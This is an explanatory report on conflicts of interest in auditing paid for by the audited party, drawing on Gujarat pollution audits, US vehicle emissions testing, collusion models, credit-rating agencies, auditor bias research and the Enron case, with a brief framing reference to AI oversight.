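# Conflicts of interest in third-party auditing, from pollution and vehicle inspection to AI

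## Why governments use private auditors, and who hires them

A third-party audit is a check of a firm against a stated standard by a body other than the firm or its trading partner. Accountants audit company books, laboratories test toys, garages test car exhausts, and engineers sample factory waste water. Governments rely on many of these checks to enforce their rules. A regulator sets a limit, a private auditor measures whether the firm meets it, and the regulator may then act on the auditor's report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, observed that in fields from financial accounting to food safety and pollution control, the firm under audit (the auditee) chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. An auditor who wants next year's contract therefore has a reason to please the client. Much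 of the evidence on whether auditors give in to this pressure comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and from private car-inspection stations. Lawmakers now face the same problem as they decide who should check the companies that build AI.

### Kinds of audit, and four meanings of "independent"

Audits are usually classified by who carries them out. BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the British edition of an international standard, describes an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation meets a set of criteria. In a first-party audit, a firm checks itself or hires someone to do so. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the firm checks it. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organisation checks it, and the standard includes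 both private certifiers and government agencies in this category.

That last class is very wide. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems written with AI in mind, gives two examples. In one, officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. In the other, Facebook commissions a non-profit organisation to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, by the legal scholar McAllister (2012), uses the term more narrowly, for an external private auditor or consultant paid by the regulated firm. The term can therefore describe either a civil servant with no stake in the result or a contractor whose income depends on the firm.

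The term "independent" is also unclear. In drafting the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the European Commission called auditors independent even though the platform would choose and pay them, as Raji and colleagues point out. It helps to ask who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the standard, and who receives the report in any audit scheme, because one answer doesn't determine the others.

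Choosing the auditor is the part of the hiring arrangement that official safeguards most often leave to the auditee. In the European Union's carbon market, which covered more than 11,000 industrial sites at the time of McAllister's article, each site contracts with a verifier to check its yearly emissions report. The verifier must be accredited, meaning that an official or officially recognised body has approved it for the work, but the site still chooses among the accredited verifiers.

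Whoever pays an auditor often chooses it too, but this need not be so. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), a study of testing stations in New York, reports that many American states fix the price of a vehicle emissions test. Garages in those states cannot compete on price, but drivers still choose the garage, so fixing the price does not let the state decide who does the test.

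Public authorities normally write the standard for audits that serve public law. A federal rule, for example, defines what an auditor of organic food must look for. In voluntary audits, the auditee may help write the standard. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of Pymetrics, a seller of hiring software, in which the company helped frame the questions its auditors would ask.

The question of who receives the report gets less attention than the other three and probably deserves more. McAllister writes that auditors in the inspection trade have long addressed their reports to the client. The client gets a detailed account of what the auditor saw, while outsiders get only a statement of pass or fail. A regulator who receives only that statement has little basis for judging the auditor's work. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure,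 suggested in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) that agencies might in some circumstances require auditors to send their results directly to the government.

An audit can meet the formal definition of a third-party audit even when the answers to all four questions favour the auditee. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a firm's audit of itself when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards. This report uses "client-pays auditing" for the common case in which the auditee both chooses and pays the auditor.

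### Why regulators do not do the work themselves

Regulators have too few inspectors for everything they need to inspect. McAllister reports that the FDA inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States in 2006, or a little over 1%. The number of facilities regulated under the US Clean Water Act doubled in ten years, while the enforcement budgets of the states, which do most of the inspecting, barely changed.

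Gujarat's Pollution Control Board was under the same strain. It was responsible for about 20,000 plants when Duflo and colleagues worked there. In 2022 the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), who audits public bodies, published a review of air-pollution control in the state. Its chapter *Other important issues* reports that the consents the board had granted under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964 between 2007–08 and 2019–20, while the samples its staff collected and analysed in a year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. In March 2021, 105 of the board's 513 approved posts were vacant.

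Private auditors relieve this shortage partly because someone other than the government pays them. When Massachusetts planned to have licensed private professionals supervise hazardous-waste clean-ups, its environmental agency estimated that it would need 519 staff to run the programme alone and 324 with private help. McAllister notes that by 2005 it was running the programme with 165, though the staff count alone doesn't show whether the agency was being economical or supervising too little. California's air regulator expected verification of greenhouse-gas reports to cost a small facility $2,000 to $8,000 a year and a large operation $10,000 to $40,000. McAllister favours private verification and concedes that it may cost more in total than public inspection, but argues that it leads to more checking than the state would otherwise carry out.

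Governments also use private auditors for their skill and convenience. A private inspection industry has existed since the 1800s, when marine insurers hired people to check that ships carrying insured goods were seaworthy, and regulators can use its staff instead of training their own. Private auditors can also work where officials cannot easily go. An American agency has little authority inside a foreign food plant, but it can recognise an auditor who lives nearby. According to ACUS, a single audit may also satisfy the regulators of several countries. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), an article on fire safety and kosher food, describes private certifiers doing reliable work where political opposition and scarce resources had frustrated the government's own efforts.

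The remaining reason, which has less to do with the state's budget, is that outsiders do not believe what firms report about themselves. Shoppers can rarely find out whether a "carbon neutral" product deserves the label, and Enriques (2024) presents third-party certification as one response to this problem. Official schemes have met the same distrust. Manufacturers used to declare to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their appliances met the Energy Star efficiency standard, but since 2011 the agency has required a certificate from an outside body. Large American polluters estimate their own releases of toxic chemicals for a public register, generally without verification, and environmental groups calculated in 2004 that the register understated releases by about 15 percent. A firm that wants to be believed may itself want an auditor, since people will trust an outsider's word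 more than the firm's own.

### Gujarat: auditors by order of a court

The scheme in Gujarat grew out of lawsuits over factories that had been polluting for years with the state's knowledge. One lawsuit reached the state's High Court after the government ordered a group of factories around Ahmedabad to stop production in October 1994. Their waste water had been running into a canal that irrigated farmland in the neighbouring district of Kheda. In *Narula Dyeing & Printing Works vs Union of India* (1995), Judge R. K. Abichandani reviewed the history of a textile works that had received its permit in 1981 on condition that it build a treatment plant within six months. The board filed three legal complaints against the works in 1988 and 1989. Its inspectors visited once a year from 1990 to 1993 and found the treatment plant idle and the waste water over the limits. In July 1994 they found the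 waste water bypassing the treatment plant.

The works told the court that its waste water was within the permitted range for acidity in a state analysis of October 1993. In the same analysis, suspended solids were at 526 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 100. This is a small example of why governments don't take a polluter's own account on trust.

This case also complicates the usual explanation that inspectors are scarce. Inspectors came, measured and recorded what they found, but the discharge continued. It is not obvious that more measurement by anyone would have helped, yet the High Court's remedy was another source of measurement. Duflo and colleagues describe its audit scheme as the first of its kind in India, introduced to make up for the perceived failure of inspections. They and the CAG date the scheme to 1996, but a 2003 order of the Gujarat High Court cites an order of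 March 1997 as the one that framed it, so the court may have settled the details in stages. The magazine Down To Earth, in *Strange but true* (1997), reported that in January 1997 the judges told polluting units on four industrial estates to shut down and criticised the board for failing to act against offenders.

The scheme covered plants with high pollution potential. The court sorted them by what they made, how much waste water they produced and where they sent it. Engineering colleges and similar institutions audited the most polluting group. Private firms audited the next group, which included, roughly speaking, makers of certain dyes that discharged between 25,000 and 100,000 litres a day. An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took pollution readings, inspected the treatment equipment and recommended improvements. A plant that submitted no audit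 risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

The answers to the four questions are mixed for the original scheme. Public authorities set the pollution limits, and the audit regulation fixed the format of the report. The auditor sent the report to both the plant and the board, which is better than the usual practice in auditing, although the CAG found in 2022 that the public still could not read these reports. However, the plant chose and paid the auditor. The court restricted auditors in other ways. For instance, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plant owners still shopped for auditors in a market until the board later began assigning them.

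The board's failure to act on audit reports, an older weakness, also persisted. In 2010 a dye manufacturers' association asked the High Court to scrap the audits. According to Duflo and colleagues, industry complained that the board did not follow up on the reports. The judges refused and, according to a news report carried by CAIN India, directed the board to act on the audits rather than leave the data unused in its archives. The board said the reports were too inaccurate to use in enforcement.

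### Licensed garages, and a structure with three parties

The United States adopted a similar arrangement for vehicle testing without a court's involvement. The EPA requires many states to run emissions-testing programmes and lets each state decide how. States can build their own stations and test cars with public employees, but most have licensed private businesses, mainly repair shops, along with some dealers and petrol stations. Bennett and colleagues say the official justifications are better service, lower costs and more consumer choice. The arrangement also appeals to drivers because a nearby garage can test and repair a car on the same visit.

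Economists describe such systems as having three tiers. The state is the principal, which wants clean exhausts but cannot watch every car. The car owner is the agent, who has to meet the standard and would rather not pay for repairs. The garage is the supervisor, which observes the agent on the principal's behalf. In the Gujarat scheme, the pollution board is the principal, the plant is the agent and the audit firm is the supervisor. In the textbook version, the principal hires the supervisor. In vehicle inspection, the state licenses the garage, but the garage's customers are the car owners it is supposed to supervise. Economists warn that a supervisor and an agent may make a side deal, with lenient supervision in return for some benefit, and garages and car owners already do business with each other.

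McAllister says the difficulty is that auditors have "two masters," a regulated firm that wants them to confirm its figures and a regulator that wants them to examine those figures.

There are practical reasons why the audited firm so often hires the auditor. A government that uses private auditors because it cannot afford inspectors is unlikely to want to pay the auditors either, and it can avoid the expense by making the firm pay. A firm that pays will expect to choose its auditor, which spares a regulator with few staff the work of matching thousands of firms to auditors. When a firm wants an audit for its own credibility, the shoppers and neighbours who would benefit from an honest one are too scattered to commission it themselves.

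Governments don't have to let firms hire their own auditors. A state can charge firms a fee and hire the auditors itself. This is in effect what happened in a later experiment in Gujarat, where auditors were paid from a central pool and assigned by lot. Agencies already collect permit fees to cover their costs, but McAllister observes that these fees often fall short of what monitoring costs, and that firms and politicians fight attempts to raise them. Governments avoid that fight by letting firms hire the auditors.

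Bennett and colleagues trace concerns about corruption and fraud in private emissions testing to the 1970s, when federal and state governments first debated whether to privatise testing. Environmental advocates objected that a garage hoping to keep a customer for years was unlikely to fully enforce the rules.

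## The case that auditors paid by their clients will be lenient

The advocates' worry about garages applies to any auditor whose client is free to leave. A strict report can cost the auditor money, while a lenient one, which passes something that fails the standard, usually doesn't. That is reason enough to worry, even if auditors are no more dishonest than other people.

If an engineer hired by a dye works reports that its waste water is at twice the legal limit, the owner may face a fine or closure, and next year he can hire somebody else. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Other owners may also hear about the engineer's report, and those who expect to fail will look for an auditor likely to pass them, which is called auditor shopping.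 An auditor known to be lenient therefore keeps its old clients and wins new ones.

Once the auditor and the client both expect a clean report, taking measurements is a waste of money. Duflo and colleagues estimated that travel, sampling and laboratory analysis for a proper audit in Gujarat cost about 26,000 rupees per plant. Yet plants in the ordinary market that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average for the entire audit, and both auditors and plants said a report could be had for 10,000 to 15,000. An auditor who took every sample would have lost money on many of these contracts, so auditors who skipped samples could undercut honest ones. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements and presumably based the reported readings on something else.

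### A simple model

The argument fits in one line. An auditor gains from leniency when

r × V > q × L

Here r is how much leniency raises the chance of keeping the client, V is the client's long-run value to the auditor, q is the chance that someone detects the false report, and L is the auditor's loss if someone does.

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose an auditor earns a margin of 10,000 a year from a client and values each year's margin at 0.9 of the previous year's. Then V is 10,000 + 9,000 + 8,100 and so on, or 10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,000. Suppose also that the client will stay with 90% probability after a lenient report and 40% after a strict one, so that r is 0.5. Leniency is then worth 50,000. If an auditor who is caught loses a licence worth 15 such clients (Gujarat's rules let one audit team take on at most 15 plants a year), L is 1,500,000. Leniency is profitable if q is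 below 50,000 / 1,500,000, or about 3.3%.

Even a penalty 15 times the client's whole value deters false reports only if the regulator catches about one in thirty of them. In Gujarat, the board's review of the reports was mostly a formality, so it must have caught a much smaller share.

The margin and the discount factor cancel out of this calculation. If the licence is worth N clients like this one, the break-even chance of detection, above which honesty is more profitable, is r / N. That is nearly 17% for an auditor with three clients and 0.05% for one with a thousand. This suggests that large audit firms should be harder to corrupt, but Moore and colleagues describe the research on firm size as inconclusive. One reason may be that the partner who signs the report has a career that depends on a handful of accounts, so N is small for that partner even in a large firm.

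The 3.3% shouldn't carry much weight, because the formula treats leniency as a single favour. A plant that never cleans up needs the favour every year, so the auditor runs the risk every year, which could lower the break-even chance to about 0.3%. But an auditor can lose a licence only once, so the second false report adds less risk than the first. If the auditor in the example does a one-off favour for all 15 clients, the break-even chance rises to about 4.5%. It also rises if the auditor saves money by skipping the measurements. Reputation and legal liability, the usual restraints on leniency, add to L.

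The formula also assumes that auditors weigh certain and possible losses evenly, which Moore and colleagues doubt. A strict report means disappointing a client and losing the income now, while the punishment for a false one is uncertain and would come later. People facing that kind of choice tend to risk the punishment, even when the odds are poor.

### Taking away the client's choice

Suppose the regulator assigns auditors to plants at random and pays them a fixed fee from a central fund that no single plant controls. The owner can neither renew the contract nor end it, so r falls to zero. That makes the left side of the inequality zero, so any chance of detection leaves a lenient auditor worse off on average. A reputation for leniency also has no value, because no owner can use it to choose an auditor.

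But the owner still wants a clean report and can offer a bribe. If the bribe is B, leniency is profitable when B > q × L. With the same licence and a 1% chance of detection, a bribe of just over 15,000 is enough. An owner who would otherwise have to buy a treatment plant might well offer more. If nobody checks the reports, q is zero and any bribe makes leniency profitable.

Duflo and colleagues therefore think the parts of such a reform depend on each other. Without backchecks, in which a second team independently repeats some of the measurements, side payments can easily undo the effect of a higher fee. Backchecks alone are weak if plant owners choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Randomly assigning auditors, on its own, fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. The fee also has to be fixed in advance, because an auditor the plant can't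 dismiss could otherwise demand a high price for a good report.

Rotation, such as Gujarat's three-year limit, is a milder remedy. In the illustrative example, an auditor who has finished the first of three audits can hope for only two more from that client, worth 19,000, and the break-even chance of detection drops from 3.3% to about 0.6%. After the third audit, the auditor has no future income from that client to protect. But an auditor who loses clients every three years must keep finding new ones, and owners looking for an easy audit will ask around, so rotation doesn't reduce the value of being known as lenient.

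### Several auditors and a race to the bottom

So far we have taken r as given. In a market, r depends on what other auditors do, because a client who gets a strict report gains by leaving only if another auditor will be more lenient.

Suppose a disappointed client can try k other auditors, and a share s of auditors are lenient. The chance that at least one of the k is lenient is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which can be used as r. If the licence is still worth 15 clients and the chance of detection is 2%, leniency is profitable only when r is above 0.3. When one auditor in ten is lenient, r is 0.10 with one rival nearby, 0.27 with three and 0.34 with four, so leniency becomes profitable with the fourth rival. Each auditor who becomes lenient also raises s for the others. Once two in ten are lenient, two rivals are enough, so auditors with only two or three rivals, who previously earned more by being strict,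 now earn more by being lenient.

This doesn't explain how leniency starts. If every auditor is strict, a failed client has nowhere better to go and r is zero. But the first auditor to turn lenient can take clients from all the others. Let a be the number of new clients that a lenient report can be expected to attract. The condition becomes

(r + a) × V > q × L

At the start r is zero and a may be large, because the only lenient auditor can win failing clients from all the others. At the end, when all are lenient, a is zero and r is large, because an auditor who turned strict would lose clients to the rest. Leniency can therefore be profitable at both stages. By the end, no auditor has gained market share and all risk losing their licences. They would all be better off if all were strict, but each has a reason not to turn strict first. Bennett and colleagues call this process by its common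 name, a "race to the bottom".

The derivation assumes that clients can tell lenient auditors from strict ones and that the regulator doesn't grow suspicious as failures disappear from the records. It also implies that each additional rival adds less to r than the one before. If one auditor in ten is lenient, the fourth rival adds seven percentage points and the tenth adds four.

New garages have the most to gain from leniency. A garage that has just opened has few customers and may not survive, so its licence is worth little and L is small. Where the state fixes the price of a test, the garage can't attract drivers with an introductory discount and has to offer something else. Bennett and colleagues expected new garages to be especially lenient for this reason. They cite a model by Branco and Villas-Boas in which new firms break the rules and become more compliant once established, and they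 can test both ideas with their records from New York garages.

Letting prices float is no cure, since free bargaining in Gujarat produced the below-cost audits.

### Collusion between the inspector and the inspected

The formal theory behind these arguments starts with a factory example. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; published version 1986) describes a worker who makes parts, an engineer who tests a sample of them for faults, and an owner who sees only that the parts arrive. If the owner can observe every payment among the three, he can get the truth by paying the engineer a flat wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

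This fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. When the worker's pay depends on the report, both can gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and the worker shares the extra money. In the extreme case, where the owner has no other evidence of quality, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. If the owner later sees some evidence of quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of the loss.

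Tirole expected the hidden payments to be favours rather than cash, because cash can serve as evidence. For example, a defence contractor might give a job to an official it used to deal with, and it can always defend the hire by saying the official is very talented. Bennett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to garages, which customers can reward for a pass with years of repair work, worth thousands of dollars a year.

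In one respect, client-pays auditing is worse than the arrangement in Tirole's factory, where the worker and engineer have to conceal their transfer. A plant that chooses and pays its auditor can reward leniency openly and legally with next year's contract. Tirole's first result, a flat wage paid by the owner, works like paying auditors from a central pool.

The theory also explains why such deals hold even though no court will enforce them. The two sides meet repeatedly, so each can punish the other for backing out. The plant's managers know how much it pollutes and can see at once whether the auditor kept the bargain, while the regulator may need years of data to suspect anything. Tirole concluded that organisations might deliberately keep these relationships short, by moving supervisors around or hiring outside consultants. He didn't think another layer of supervision would solve the problem,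 noting that countries with a special police force to check the police still have trouble.

In his model, the engineer tests the parts before misreporting the results. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added a version in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The below-cost audits in Gujarat look more like this second kind of collusion.

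### Rating agencies and the choice of the best report

The theory closest to auditor shopping is about credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default and are usually paid by the bond's issuer. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models an issuer that sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating made public. No issuer wants a bad rating published, so the agency earns its fee only on good ones. The agency has private but imperfect information about the bond. If it calls a bad bond good and the bond then defaults, investors learn that it lied and ignore its ratings from then on.

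The agency inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than the loss it expects from damage to its reputation. This is nearly the inequality above, with the fee in place of r × V. The fee it can charge depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. In a boom there are more such investors and defaults are rarer, so inflated ratings become more likely while mistakes are building up. Large and repeat issuers also get better treatment, as we would expect if their V is higher.

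Bolton and colleagues then add a second agency. Over a wide range of cases, the market works less well than it does with one, even though two opinions could inform investors better. The issuer can collect both ratings and publish only the more favorable one, and trusting investors don't ask about the other. Similarly, a New York driver whose car fails inspection can take it to any other station for the retest.

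The second agency does harm mainly by giving the issuer more ratings to choose from, even if both agencies are truthful, so this result supports a narrower claim than a race to the bottom. A single agency can earn more from an inflated rating than either of two competitors, though it probably also has more future business to lose. Two truthful agencies still serve investors better than one that inflates. Bennett and colleagues cite the model as a reason to think that monopolies may be less corrupt, but it mostly describes issuers shopping for ratings.

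Bolton and colleagues also consider two remedies. If issuers must pay before they see the rating, agencies have no reason to inflate it. If agencies must publish every rating they produce, issuers cannot shop for the best one. But an agency paid upfront also has no reason to work hard. If good analysis is costly and nobody can check it, the agency will do as little as it can, its ratings will be uninformative, and issuers will stop buying them. Bolton and colleagues therefore wanted someone to oversee the agencies' methods. Auditors paid a flat fee from a central pool present the same problem, since they could collect the fee without doing the work.

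### Auditors who don't know they are biased

In everything above, the auditor knows the report is false. A group of psychologists and management scholars thinks this is the less common case. In 1997, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people cannot judge a company impartially, even when they try to, if it hires and pays them and can fire them.

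People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it, usually without realising it. Auditors also approve or reject figures that someone else has prepared, and people are more willing to accept a biased proposal than to make one. Moore and colleagues call the gradual result "moral seduction", in which nobody decides to commit fraud, at least until the end. For example, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second, the client goes a little further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the third year the accounts plainly break the rules, and by the fourth the auditor is helping to hide it.

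The most direct evidence comes from Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 professional auditors five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, even though no money was at stake, nobody had to justify an answer to the supposed client, and the consent form had mentioned auditor independence and bias. The difference is modest, though, and when the auditors gave the figures they thought were right, the gap between the groups was not statistically significant.

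A second experiment tested whether people can set the bias aside when they are paid to. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each then gave a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The way the agents were rewarded for their role, whether with a fixed fee, a share of the result or the prospect of future business, made no significant difference to these estimates. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

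These volunteers had openly taken sides just before, which auditors aren't supposed to do, so the experiment probably overstates the problem for auditors. There is also evidence that some people know they are being lenient. At Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, senior people overruled an internal standards group's recommendations about the Enron account. In 2007, an analyst at a rating agency wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

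### Where the predictions differ

If auditors decide how lenient to be by calculation, they should respond to each term in the formula. More backchecks or heavier penalties should make reports more accurate. Leniency should be greatest where clients are valuable and rival auditors are nearby. An auditor working under two systems at once should be lenient with the plants that choose their auditor and report truthfully on the plants that don't.

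Tirole's theory also predicts that leniency will grow the longer an auditor and client deal with each other. Moore and colleagues list several studies in which audit quality fell as the relationship lengthened. Those results fit Tirole's theory and moral seduction equally well.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore concluded in a 2002 article that if the bias is unconscious, penalties should do little, because people don't expect punishment for something they don't think they are doing. According to a summary by the accountant Martin, they also doubted that stricter standards would help, since even slight ambiguity is enough to produce bias, and thought that making auditors disclose their conflicts could make the bias worse. They wanted to remove the incentives that cause it. If the bias is unconscious, investigators who look for incriminating messages should also usually find none, as happened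 to members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission when they held hearings in 2000 on whether consulting work was tainting audits.

Unconscious bias should be strongest where the auditor has to use judgement, as in valuing a company's goodwill. A laboratory reading of suspended solids leaves much less scope for it, and unconscious bias cannot explain a reading reported for a sample that nobody took. Deliberate leniency is therefore the more likely explanation in pollution and exhaust tests.

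The two accounts disagree most clearly about bonuses for accuracy. Suppose clients still choose their auditors, but the regulator pays extra for reports that match a backcheck. A calculating auditor will become honest if the bonus is large enough, while an unconsciously biased one will mostly try harder but stay biased. Both accounts predict an improvement when clients can no longer hire and fire their auditors. A reform that makes this change and adds backchecks and bonuses at the same time could therefore work well without showing which account is right.

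## The case that client-paid auditors can be kept honest

Defenders of client-pays auditing accept that the client's fee is a temptation. They argue that most auditors have more to lose than one fee, and that the law can give them even more to lose from a false report. DeAngelo (1981) gave the classic version of this argument in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper.

An auditor spends a lot in the first year learning how a new client's books work. To win the contract, it bids less than that work costs and earns the money back through later fees. A client can take away those later profits by leaving early, which gives it some power over the auditor. But if an auditor bends the rules for one client and others find out, it may lose the profits from all of them. DeAngelo treated these profits as a "collateral bond", a kind of deposit that the auditor forfeits by cheating. The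 bond grows with the number of clients, which again favours large audit firms. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treated the spread of an auditor's income over many clients as the main private safeguard of quality.

In this view, clients also have their own reasons to want a strict auditor. A company that sells shares to the public needs investors to believe its accounts. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, observed that companies often drop a satisfactory local accountant for a well-known national firm when they first sell securities. People usually attribute this to pressure from underwriters, the banks that bring the securities to market. If underwriters and investors trust some auditors less than others, a company with a weak auditor will pay more to raise money.

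Auditors paid by the client may also know things that state inspectors don't. An auditor who returns each year knows the client's business better than an official can after a short visit. Firms may also tell more to an auditor they pay. Credit-rating agencies, for example, take a company's private information into account only if the company pays them.

Simunic and Stein doubted parts of DeAngelo's reasoning. When they wrote, nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall after the first year. They also thought the link between the bond and thorough investigation was vague. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Fear of losing clients is a good reason not to hide a problem, but less clearly a reason to look for one.

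Some direct evidence suggests that auditors don't simply give in to their most valuable clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of local audit offices, reports that among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger clients might not survive. Larger clients also made less use of the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to improve reported profits. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations.

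### Whether clients leave a discredited auditor

In the United States, auditors' concern for their reputation is hard to separate from their fear of lawsuits, because the largest firms have the most to lose from both. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) therefore studies Japan, where investors had almost no way to sue auditors. In 2005, the cosmetics company Kanebo revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Its auditor was ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms and an affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Prosecutors indicted three of the firm's auditors, who admitted their part in the fraud, and in May 2006 the financial regulator suspended the firm's audit work for two months.

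About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients then left for good. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects, which need investors' trust more, were more likely to leave. The clients that left did not follow their old audit partners to new firms, so they were probably not just avoiding the disruption of the suspension. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found that the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients fell on news of its poor audits, although Skinner and Srinivasan found only a small fall.

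The case shows that an auditor's reputation can matter without lawsuits, but ChuoAoyama's was hard to damage. The larger of the two firms that merged to form it had already failed to stop three other accounting frauds. The merged firm remained one of the country's largest until the regulator acted, and even then about three-quarters of its clients stayed. It closed only after irregularities emerged at another client.

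American companies also seem to watch which auditors other companies trust. The University of Michigan's *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* describes a study by Mehta, Francis and Zhao of cases in which an industry's leading company left one of the six largest audit firms because it wanted a better audit. Other companies in the industry became 36% more likely to dismiss that firm over the next two years.

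### Enron, and the law that followed

Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid much of its debt and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen was one of the world's biggest audit firms, so it had about as large a bond as any auditor could have, and by DeAngelo's reasoning no single client should have been worth the risk.

Before Enron, Andersen's audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona had also gone badly wrong, and Skinner and Srinivasan cite settlements of $27 million, $110 million and $217 million over them. Some clients began leaving in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's problems were public. After US prosecutors indicted the firm in the Enron case, the rest left and Andersen collapsed.

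Defenders can point out that the market and the courts punished Andersen about as severely as possible, but the punishment came too late to prevent the false accounts. The partners on the Enron account depended on that client far more than the firm did. A government might also hesitate to close another large auditor now that only four firms of that size remain.

The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and required a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. But the company still chose and paid its auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew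 of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

The new oversight board publishes the results of its inspections, which gives clients information about auditors that they previously lacked. The accounting scholar Brian Daugherty told Compliance Week that small audit firms with bad results were more likely to lose their listed clients. Those clients typically moved to small firms without a published failing. This is what the defence predicts, though it depended on public inspection.

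The act also required auditors to tell investors about any "material weakness" in a company's internal controls, meaning a flaw that could let a serious accounting error through. An auditor who finds one has done the job well, but Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, found that auditors' local offices grew more slowly after reporting them. For each additional weakness an office reported, its growth over the next year was 2.2% lower in clients and 6.1% lower in fees. They excluded clients that quit after a bad report, so the loss came from other companies staying away. The effect was larger when the criticised company was larger and so more visible.

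Auditors therefore have to consider their reputation both with investors, who may value strictness, and with the companies that hire them. Investors' vigilance can add to the pressure on auditors to be lenient, because a company that discloses a weakness then pays more to borrow. The share of internal-control reports that disclosed a weakness fell from 15.88% soon after the act to 4.87% in 2018. The fall may be due partly to better controls and partly to auditors keeping quiet about weaknesses.

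The overall record of company audits since then looks fairly good. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that misstatements serious enough to make a company reissue its accounts have been relatively rare among listed American companies since 2007, compared with a common benchmark of 5% for acceptable audit risk. Of the 20 board audit-committee members interviewed for the paper, 19 said that audit quality was strong. However, the misstatement rate includes only errors that somebody found and corrected, and the committee members were judging a service that people in their position buy.

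Liability is a weaker threat than it may seem. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misstated accounts, or 17%. Many of the other auditors may have done nothing wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often guilty auditors escape. But all of these misstatements had already come to light, and an auditor can't be charged over one that nobody has noticed. The SEC was also less likely to charge the largest audit firms, perhaps because they do better work, as DeAngelo would expect, or because they are harder to bring a case against.

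Congress considered making companies change audit firms periodically, which would have limited the client's power over its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour, but the act did not require it. The European Union later did. Research on whether such rules improve audits is mixed, probably because they have effects in both directions. A new auditor looks at the accounts afresh and has fewer years of fees to protect. But it also knows less about the company, and if DeAngelo is right about first-year costs, frequent changes reduce auditors' long-run profits and so leave them with a smaller bond.

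### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The effect of client payment is hard to measure in company audits, because nearly all companies pay their own auditors. Bond ratings allow a comparison, because the rating agencies changed who paid. They charged investors until the early 1970s, when they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Around the same time, cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying.

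*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares how the two main agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), rated the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain the rise, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

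The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

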